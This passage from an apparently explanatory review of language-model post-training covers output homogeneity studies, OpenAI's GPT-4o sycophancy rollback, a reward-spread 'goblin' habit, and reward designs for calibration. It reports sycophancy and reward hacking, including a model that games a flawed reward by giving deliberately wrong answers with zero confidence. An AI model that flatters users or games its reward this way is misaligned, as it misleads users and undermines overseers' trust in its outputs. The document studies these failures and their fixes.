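But the recognition test may exaggerate what the models had lost, because it offers the same two options as the training questions. A model trained to pick the individualist option may keep picking it when asked which option is collectivist, and so fail the test even if it could still tell the two apart. Two findings support this possibility. Some partly trained models that no longer picked the other side's option could still write their own arguments for that side, although further training weakened this ability too. A short round of training on recognition questions also raised both recognition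 and steering in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed in place.

Such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering questions have similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. They also designed their training to be far more one-sided than commercial post-training, which combines many goals and values. A commercial model's loss of steerability depends on how often its training data favour the same side of a disagreement.

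## What released models show

Few developers publish the intermediate copies that made the Olmo 3 comparison possible. For most widely used models, outside researchers can only send prompts and study the answers. Such studies can cover many companies' models, but the clearest links between a model's outputs and a reward come from two incidents that OpenAI investigated using its own records.

### One-word answers

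Parikh's census of 105 models used prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and usually gave each prompt to every model eight times. One-word answers can be compared by exact match, without embeddings or an AI judge. Across all the models, 95% of the trees named were oaks. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

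Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second choice. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Models also often gave the same answer when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

People also favour certain answers, so Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with published norms from about 2004, in which US undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. Parikh treated each student's first response as equivalent to a one-word answer. In 18 of the 20 categories, the most common answer had a larger share among the models than among the students, with an average share of 69% against 36%. Only 31% of the students began with "oak". The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named their own first and the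 models' answers were more spread out.

The models still varied less than the students when Parikh gave each model only one vote per category, so repetition within each model does not explain the gap. The models had 2.2 effectively distinct answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. The students had a different task, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a broader group of people would probably have varied even more than the students did.

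Parikh then scored each model by how improbable its answers were, given the answers of all the others. Each additional bit means the answers were half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 conformed most, at 1.00 bit, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Phi-4 conformed least, at 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers and judged 15 valid. Most of the rest did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, so part of Phi-4's originality consists of mistakes.

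### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang and colleagues looked for the same effect in longer answers. They chose 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests and got 25 models to answer each one 50 times. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same one. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases.

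Jiang and colleagues reported a baseline similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a topic and vocabulary. They measured pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

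Suppose that pairs of answers have an average similarity of 0.85 when they share an idea and 0.70 when they don't. If a model's answers had an average similarity of 0.80 across all pairs, about two thirds of the pairs would share an idea.

Some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that pairs in the original study had similarity scores above 0.8 two to three times as often as their own pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough because the original figure appears to be the share of prompts on which a single model's average score exceeded 0.8, while the new figures count individual pairs from many models.

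The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time formed two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 answers supplied by the original team. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers were, if anything, more concentrated than it implied. Time was also an unusually favourable choice for showing a lack of variety, because its metaphors were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

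Neither study compares the models' answers with people's, and people have described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Parikh's results are therefore stronger evidence that models agree more than people do, though only for one-word answers.

### Claims about the world

Answers can share a style and still give different information. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the claims that answers contained. They put 155 topics into 200 templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and sent the prompts to 27 models. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that implied each other. If p is a group's share of the claims, the effective number of distinct claims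 is

e^(−Σ p log p)

Four equally common claims score 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

Every model scored below a collection of up to 40 Google results per topic, which averaged 3,110 effective claims. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621. Wright and colleagues consider this gap a lower bound, because their sample captured less of the full range of claims on the web. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Giving a model search results raised its score.

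The comparison with search matters to people who use a chat model in place of a search engine. It does not show that a model's output varies less than 200 essays by one person would, because the web pages had many authors. The measure also counts false claims, so an invented date adds as much variety as a real one. If small models invent more, errors could explain part of their higher scores. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

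Parikh found the opposite trend in some of the same families. With successive releases, GPT models' one-word answers tended to become more conventional, while their claims became more varied in Wright and colleagues' data. Both findings can be true, and a single diversity score would hide the difference. For example, a model may always choose the oak when it has to name one tree, yet mention more species than earlier models did in an essay about trees.

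### Names in fiction

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines how models name characters, a choice with no correct answer. The researchers used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, some with ordinary prompts and others with methods intended to vary the names. With ordinary prompts, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, the rate expected if about 14 names were equally likely.

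Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. Real-world popularity does not explain this. Leo was also the most common name in the French birth register, but it accounted for only 0.7% of births, compared with 16.6% of characters in the French stories. In the other languages, none of the models' five most frequent names was among the five most popular real names. Novelists may prefer unusual names, so birth registers are an imperfect standard for fiction, but that preference would not explain why a model keeps using the same unusual name.

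These stories also had to include five given pictures or words in a fixed order, which may have affected the names the models chose. Letting the models reason before writing did not reduce the repetition.

### Writing with a base model and a tuned model

The studies so far compare finished models with one another, with people or with the web. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003, a model trained on human feedback. The order was random. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

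Writers accepted a suggestion for about 70% of their requests with either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it. Padmakumar and He had another language model summarise each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists overlapped.

| Writing condition | Average overlap between essays on a topic | Share of key points that were distinct |
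|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 94.1% |
| With the base model | 0.158 | 92.7% |
| With the feedback-trained model | 0.166 | 87.7% |

Only writing with the feedback-trained model was significantly less varied than writing alone, and the effect was modest. The share of distinct points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the three conditions ranked in the same order at every threshold tried. The loss of variety came mainly from text the model supplied. Its five suggestions were more alike than the base model's, while the writers' own sentences were about as varied as before.

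Each writer worked under all three conditions in random order, so differences between writers are unlikely to explain the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of model affected the essays. It does not show that the reward caused the effect, because text-davinci-003 was also trained on example answers and may not have started from the same base model.

More recently, Jang and colleagues (see the previous section) compared base and tuned models on simple sampling tasks. The average error rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.34 in the tuned version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. They also asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. A model can therefore repeat itself heavily without agreeing with other models, so repetition within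 a model and agreement between models may have different explanations.

### Why answers alone rarely identify a cause

Different models may give similar answers because their developers trained them on the same web pages, on each other's answers or on similar ratings. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text from other models as possible causes, but say the causes remain unclear because developers keep the details private. Companies also change model size, data and training methods together, so a trend across releases doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

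In the models whose training stages Parikh could examine, the agreement began before any reward was applied. Given a short list of the 105 models' most common answers, open base models ranked the most common one first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT and 57% after reinforcement learning. Some of the rise during SFT may reflect the model learning to answer questions at all.

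The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%, but preference training reduced this to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. The SFT data included a simulated tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples, so it is unproven that they caused the habit. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a similar case in which Hamilton and Mimno traced stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

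Two DeepSeek models show that training a base model further can also make its answers less conventional. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, respectively, on Parikh's scale. DeepSeek gave V3.2 both additional training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so it is unclear from the scores which caused the difference.

How conformist a model looks can also depend on run-time settings that have nothing to do with how its developer trained it. When Parikh turned off reasoning in 25 models that allow it, their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

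### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike outsiders, developers can see records such as the rewards, the training data and saved copies of the model. OpenAI used such records after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its more detailed second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

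A small change in how the rewards are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.6 points more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering answer 1 point more. If the ratings get 20% of the weight and the primary reward 80%, the candid answer scores 0.28 points higher overall. If the ratings get 40% and the primary reward 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.04 points higher. At β = 0.01, the closed-form optimum would then multiply the odds of flattery by about 55. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

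The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which tracked sycophancy specifically, and did well in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could have had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

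By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

OpenAI's explanation is better evidence about the reward than a comparison of finished models, because the company knew what it had changed. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment, and restoring the old model reversed every change at once. The company did not report results for a version trained without the new reward, so it remains unknown how much of the sycophancy users' ratings caused.

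### How goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful fault in more detail. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and the company later noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

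OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers that mentioned the creatures. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the reward model responded to the words themselves. Training would spread the words in either case.

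The habit of mentioning these creatures also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when those instructions were present. As training continued, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI thinks the habit could then grow through later supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because developers reuse models' answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and its SFT data contained many examples of them. Someone comparing training stages could have blamed SFT for a habit that a reward had helped to create in an earlier model.

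OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed its reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. It has not published a comparison of training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, and outsiders cannot check the scores or the data. Even so, its records show how the reward came to affect unrelated answers, which nobody could have established from the answers alone.

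## Trials of corrected rewards

Developers can limit how far training exploits a flawed reward, or change the reward itself. Limiting exploitation mostly slows the damage. Changing the reward has worked best for stated confidence, where a small addition to a correctness reward gives models a higher score for expressing honest doubt than for expressing false certainty.

### Limits on optimisation

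The KL penalty grows with distance from the starting model, so it gives little protection against a fault the starting model already has. Suppose the reward overvalues a shortcut that appears in 10% of the starting model's answers. Training can spread it to half of all answers at a KL divergence of only 0.51, which is a penalty of 0.05 reward points at β = 0.1. If the shortcut had started at 0.1%, the penalty for reaching half of all answers would have been 0.28 points.

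*ARMOR* (2026) examined the penalty in training runs where over-optimisation was setting in. The penalty was based on distance from the best model so far instead of the original one. The model could still collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already produced them. When β was raised to 1.0, the penalty suppressed all changes alike, including useful ones.

Some developers therefore keep a moderate penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In the closed-form optimum, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), so i rounds multiply it by e^(ir/β). Keeping the original reference and dividing β by i gives the same optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two methods on a small summarisation model. Lowering β in steps gave higher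 gold scores than a fixed β, and resetting the reference gave higher scores still. Since the two methods have the same optimum, the advantage must come from the path of training. The paper attributes it to resets keeping the model near answers on which the reward model has proved reliable. However, a reset also carries over any shortcut the model has already learned, the weakness that *ARMOR* describes.

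*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage a flawed proxy can do but doesn't fix the proxy. The paper also notes that some recent reasoning models were trained successfully with rule-based rewards and no penalty. Developers who use a penalty often clip extreme values when estimating the divergence, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that this clipping introduces another error. Even a penalty computed exactly can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

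To stop training early enough, developers need a sign that true quality has begun to fall, and the proxy reward doesn't provide one. Miao and colleagues found a possible sign in their reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short internal summary before scoring it. During over-optimisation, the summaries of many of the trained model's answers became outliers, and developers can use an index of how far they strayed to decide when to stop. But an index of outliers is unlikely to detect a fault that looks ordinary, such as agreeing with a user's mistake as the starting model often did. Stopping early also doesn't help much when quality falls from the first steps, as it did in the legal model described earlier.

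### Repairing the reward model

An ensemble replaces one reward model with several and lowers the reward where they disagree. Suppose three reward models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer 4, 2.5 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5, but its scores have a variance of 1.5. If the reward is the average minus half the variance, the second answer gets 1.75, which is less than the first answer's 2. This guards against errors peculiar to one model, but not against a bias that all three learned from the same raters.

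Miao and colleagues used an ensemble of this kind as a baseline for InfoRM, a reward model trained to keep only the information in an answer that helps predict the raters' choices. In their simulation, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences and the proxies had at most 1.4 billion parameters. With InfoRM as the proxy, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score, even when a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label.

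InfoRM was also used to train models on real preference data, and GPT-4 compared the answers. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM model won 54.5% of comparisons against a model trained on a standard reward model and lost 12%. When the standard model's training included a KL penalty, InfoRM won 49% and lost 19.5%, so the penalty closed part of the gap. InfoRM removes features that don't help predict the ratings. If raters like agreement or confident phrasing, those features do help predict the ratings, so InfoRM isn't designed to remove them.

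Corrections for length and style change either the data, as when DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, or the score, by subtracting an estimate of the points added by extra words. The audit by Fein and colleagues showed that such corrections can go too far. An estimate fitted to a whole dataset is prone to this error because some prompts need longer answers. Suppose padding adds 0.1 points per 100 words, but across the dataset each extra 100 words is associated with 0.5 more points. Subtracting 0.5 would then remove 0.4 points too many for every 100 words of useful explanation. An audit can reveal the error in the scores, but to find out whether the correction improves answers, researchers would also have to train a model on the corrected reward and check its answers for missing content.

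### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for one fault, agreement with a user's false belief. They consider all possible models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. From these they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum, so as to keep as much as possible of what training achieved. That model turns out to be the optimum for a slightly different reward, which subtracts a fixed amount λ from every answer that endorses the false belief:

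λ = β × log(m₁/m₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrective ones. In the earlier example, agreement scored 1, correction scored 0.5 and β was 0.25. The formula gives λ = 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal, so agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%.

The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers, but not the balance within each group. In another earlier example, one agreeing answer in 100 contained a phrase that the reward model greatly overvalued. At β = 0.25, a λ of about 0.85 would keep agreement at 30%, but nearly all the agreeing answers would still contain the phrase. The method also uses the starting model's agreement rate as its target, so a model that was already sycophantic stays that way.

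Calculating λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty holds only the average rate steady. With either version, the developer must know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably. A detector might be another language model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. Agreement can be implicit, and a model trained against a detector may learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses.

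Shapira and colleagues describe their work on the penalty as theoretical and did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N selection. This result supports the general idea of a penalty, but the specific advantage of Shapira and colleagues' version, that it sacrifices as little as possible of the rest of the training, is still untested.

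### Why honest confidence can be the best report

Rewards for calibration have had far more testing. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed the best-known one, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score for that answer:

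right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q², which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 99% gives 0.21 and stating 30% gives 0.27. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

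The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. In the toy task described earlier, a model learned to give invalid answers with zero confidence. Under RLCR this earns nothing, and any genuine attempt with honest confidence earns more. Other combinations can make the deliberate error pay, as these expected rewards show:

| Answer, with honest confidence | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice Brier | Minus Brier alone |
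|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of being right | 0.81 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 60% chance | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 30% chance | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than any answer that isn't certain to be right. If the Brier score is counted twice, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so the model earns the most by attempting the easy questions and deliberately getting the hard ones wrong.

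### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They require that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, that honest confidence gives the highest expected reward, and that this highest reward never falls as the chance of being right increases. For smooth functions, all this comes down to having f and g change with confidence in the right directions and satisfy two further conditions:

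q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0 at every q

f(0) ≥ g(0)

The equation means that a small change away from honest confidence does not increase the reward. The inequality means that at zero confidence, a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. Counting the Brier score twice satisfies the equation but not the inequality, because at zero confidence a right answer receives −1 and a wrong one receives 0. A plain correctness reward weakly satisfies both conditions because it does not depend on confidence.

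Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. One of their tasks used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, with two of the supplied sources removed at random. The table gives accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
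| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting the Brier score twice reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The theory describes only the incentive, which training doesn't always follow. The doubled Brier score did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but destroyed accuracy on another. A reward can also satisfy every condition and still train badly. One such reward, which penalises confident errors very heavily, left accuracy on the second set's easy problems at 33%, compared with 53% for a reward based on correctness alone.

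The safe rewards also differ in how heavily they punish overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered them on this scale and found that the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward punished less. A developer can therefore choose a reward that favours caution, which may suit medical questions better than trivia.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, without a KL penalty, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. On similar new questions, accuracy was nearly equal, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary RLVR, but expected calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR. In mathematics, accuracy was again nearly equal, and calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR.

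The HotpotQA models were also tested on six other sets of questions, including general knowledge, science and mathematics. On these, the base model's calibration error was 0.40. RLVR raised it to 0.46 and RLCR lowered it to 0.21, with slightly higher accuracy. Confidence that is off by 21 percentage points on average is still a poor guide, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

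RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, so the improvement could have come from the analysis instead of the reward. To test this, Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for the same analysis, which reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09, so most of the gain came from the reward.

A less radical alternative is to leave the RLVR model unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first is right. This approach had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other question sets, slightly worse than RLCR, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did in mathematics. Its main disadvantage is that it requires running two large models.

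### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, confidence and correctness are usually still somewhat correlated, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. This conflict concerns the direction of each training step, so it doesn't contradict the proof that accuracy and honest confidence are both best at the optimum.

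Decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO) rewards the model's reasoning and answer separately from its stated confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the correctness reward. The confidence tokens lose more reward the further the stated confidence is from a target. That target is a weighted average of the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right and the result of the current attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If six of eight attempts are right and the two values have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for the right attempts and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

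DCPO uses the absolute distance from the target rather than its square, and Tan and colleagues observe that this does not guarantee honest confidence. If the model in the example can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, always stating 0.875 gives an average distance of 0.125, while the honest 0.75 gives 0.19. With a squared distance, 0.75 would be the best confidence to state.

DCPO did better than RLCR in practice when Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. DCPO had an average calibration error of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 0.139 and 56.5% for RLCR. On AIME 2024, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8%, against 40.0% for ordinary RLVR, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to about two of them. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the RLVR model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when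 it also had to state its confidence. The second figure is the fairer comparison, and RLCR scored about one point below it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found no loss in a later comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the same model with each method and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading tasks. They also tried CalibSFT, a preparatory stage of their own.

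| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B as released) | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 44.0% | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |
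| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.17 |

RLCR and DCPO were both at least as accurate as RLVR here. The two studies used different training software and benchmarks, and neither shows which difference matters. Together they suggest that combining the rewards can reduce accuracy but doesn't necessarily do so. A reduction may occur because RLCR gives very little reward for attempts at hard questions. An attempt with a 5% chance of success receives 0.05 on average under a correctness reward, but at most 0.0025 under RLCR, so the pressure to improve on such questions is weak.

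### Why models need practice at doubting

CalibSFT addresses a problem that changing the reward cannot solve. Before this kind of training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. Updates are proportional to an output's probability (see the drift equation above), so a model that hardly ever states 20% confidence has little chance to learn when 20% is right. During RLCR training, calibration error fell, but the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and its stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values.

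To correct this, Wang and colleagues had the model answer each training question 50 times and replaced the confidence it stated in each answer with a target. Like DCPO's target, this was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that answer. They selected equal numbers of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would have been 0 or 1. Then they fine-tuned the model to imitate the confidence in every example, but the reasoning only in examples with correct answers.

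The clearest improvement was on MinervaMath, a difficult benchmark, where applying CalibSFT before DCPO reduced the calibration error from 0.2905 to 0.0883. DCPO's average calibration error in mathematics fell only from 0.12 to 0.10. The gains outside mathematics were bigger, although all the training was on mathematics problems.

Training with CalibSFT alone, without a reward, gave about the same calibration error in mathematics as RLCR. Poor calibration after RLVR therefore comes partly from what the model had learned to output before RLVR, and suitable examples can correct much of it. But outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone made the model worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and reinforcement learning reversed that.

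### Ranking answers without stating confidence

For some purposes, such as choosing among several attempts, right answers only need to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPO, a method that trains for this directly. CAPO measures confidence as the average log-probability per token and compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Ordinary RLVR reinforces all right answers to a question equally, but CAPO reinforces a right answer more strongly when a wrong answer has higher confidence. With the setting used for the larger model, a pair gets a weight of 0.27 if the right answer's confidence is 0.5 higher than the wrong answer's, and 0.73 if it is 0.5 lower.

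CAPO was about as accurate as RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the probability that a 7-billion-parameter model had higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one rose from 54% to 79%; random ranking would give 50%. This measures ranking, not calibration, and the trial did not include stated confidence, so the result can't be compared directly with those for RLCR or DCPO.

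To keep training stable, CAPO ignores right answers to which the starting model gives a very low probability, on the grounds that they are probably lucky guesses. But some of them may be unusual, valid solutions, and training would then do nothing to make those more common.

### Paying for "I don't know"

A user can set a threshold on any confidence measure and ignore answers that score below it. In CAPO's tests of this approach, its models were right more often than the alternatives when both answered the same share of questions. A developer can also build the threshold into the reward by penalising wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points at t = 0.75.

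The model may stop attempting questions it could have learned to answer. Suppose it solves a problem half the time. At this threshold an attempt earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on average, so training favours "I don't know". With practice the model might have reached 90%, where an attempt earns 0.6 on average. Once it declines every time, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce. To measure this risk, researchers would have to count how often a trained model declines questions that it can solve when told to answer.

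Rewarding stated confidence avoids committing to one abstention threshold, because the model still attempts an answer and the user can choose the threshold later. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up abstention scores over a range of thresholds gives a reward that a model cannot expect to increase by misstating its confidence. If each threshold t has the weight 2(1 − t), the result is RLCR's reward. Stating 70% confidence then earns the weighted total the model would get by answering at every threshold below 70% and declining at every higher one.

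Tan and colleagues leave to future work how a model should respond when a question lacks the necessary information. It could reply with full confidence that the information is missing, or speculate with confidence near zero. Exact-match grading marks the first reply wrong, even though it may be more useful.

### Splitting the reward

Most of these trials rely on questions whose answers a program can check. A judge or reward model would have to grade an essay or a piece of advice, and the model's stated confidence would then match the chance of approval. If a judge accepts 90% of the answers but only 60% are true, the reward favours stating 90% confidence.

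Parris proposes a scheme called Constitutional Reward Stratification for the wider range of answers. It replaces the single score with four, for epistemic quality, practical usefulness, format and the disclosure of uncertainty. It also adjusts for subject, so an error in medicine can be penalised more heavily than one in casual conversation. The uncertainty score is protected, so training may not trade it for gains on the others. Parris does not want to reward all hedging. The scheme is presented as a proposal for others to test.

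When the scores conflict, training still has to make one answer more likely than another, and keeping the scores separate does not determine which. Suppose a plain answer gets 1.0 for usefulness and 0 for disclosing uncertainty, and a more careful one gets 0.6 and 0.5. If disclosure has half the weight of usefulness, the plain answer wins 1.0 to 0.85. If the weights are equal, the careful answer wins 1.1 to 1.0. Parris accepts that trade-offs remain but gives no rule for settling them.

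Protected status could mean that training maximises the other scores while keeping disclosure above a set minimum. Shapira and colleagues solved the same kind of problem for agreement. Under a KL penalty, the solution here would likewise be a single combined reward, with just enough weight on disclosure to meet the minimum. The separate scores would still help developers choose that weight and see which quality was suffering. If disclosure took absolute priority instead, the model might fill its answers with caveats unless something checked that the doubts were justified.

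DCPO comes closest to a test of separate rewards. When Ma and colleagues applied its two rewards jointly to the whole output instead of to separate parts, calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%. DCPO could separate the rewards because the model stated its confidence separately, at the end of the output. In ordinary prose, a remark such as "the evidence for this is weak" is both part of the answer and a statement of doubt, so there is no obvious way to assign its words to one reward or the other.

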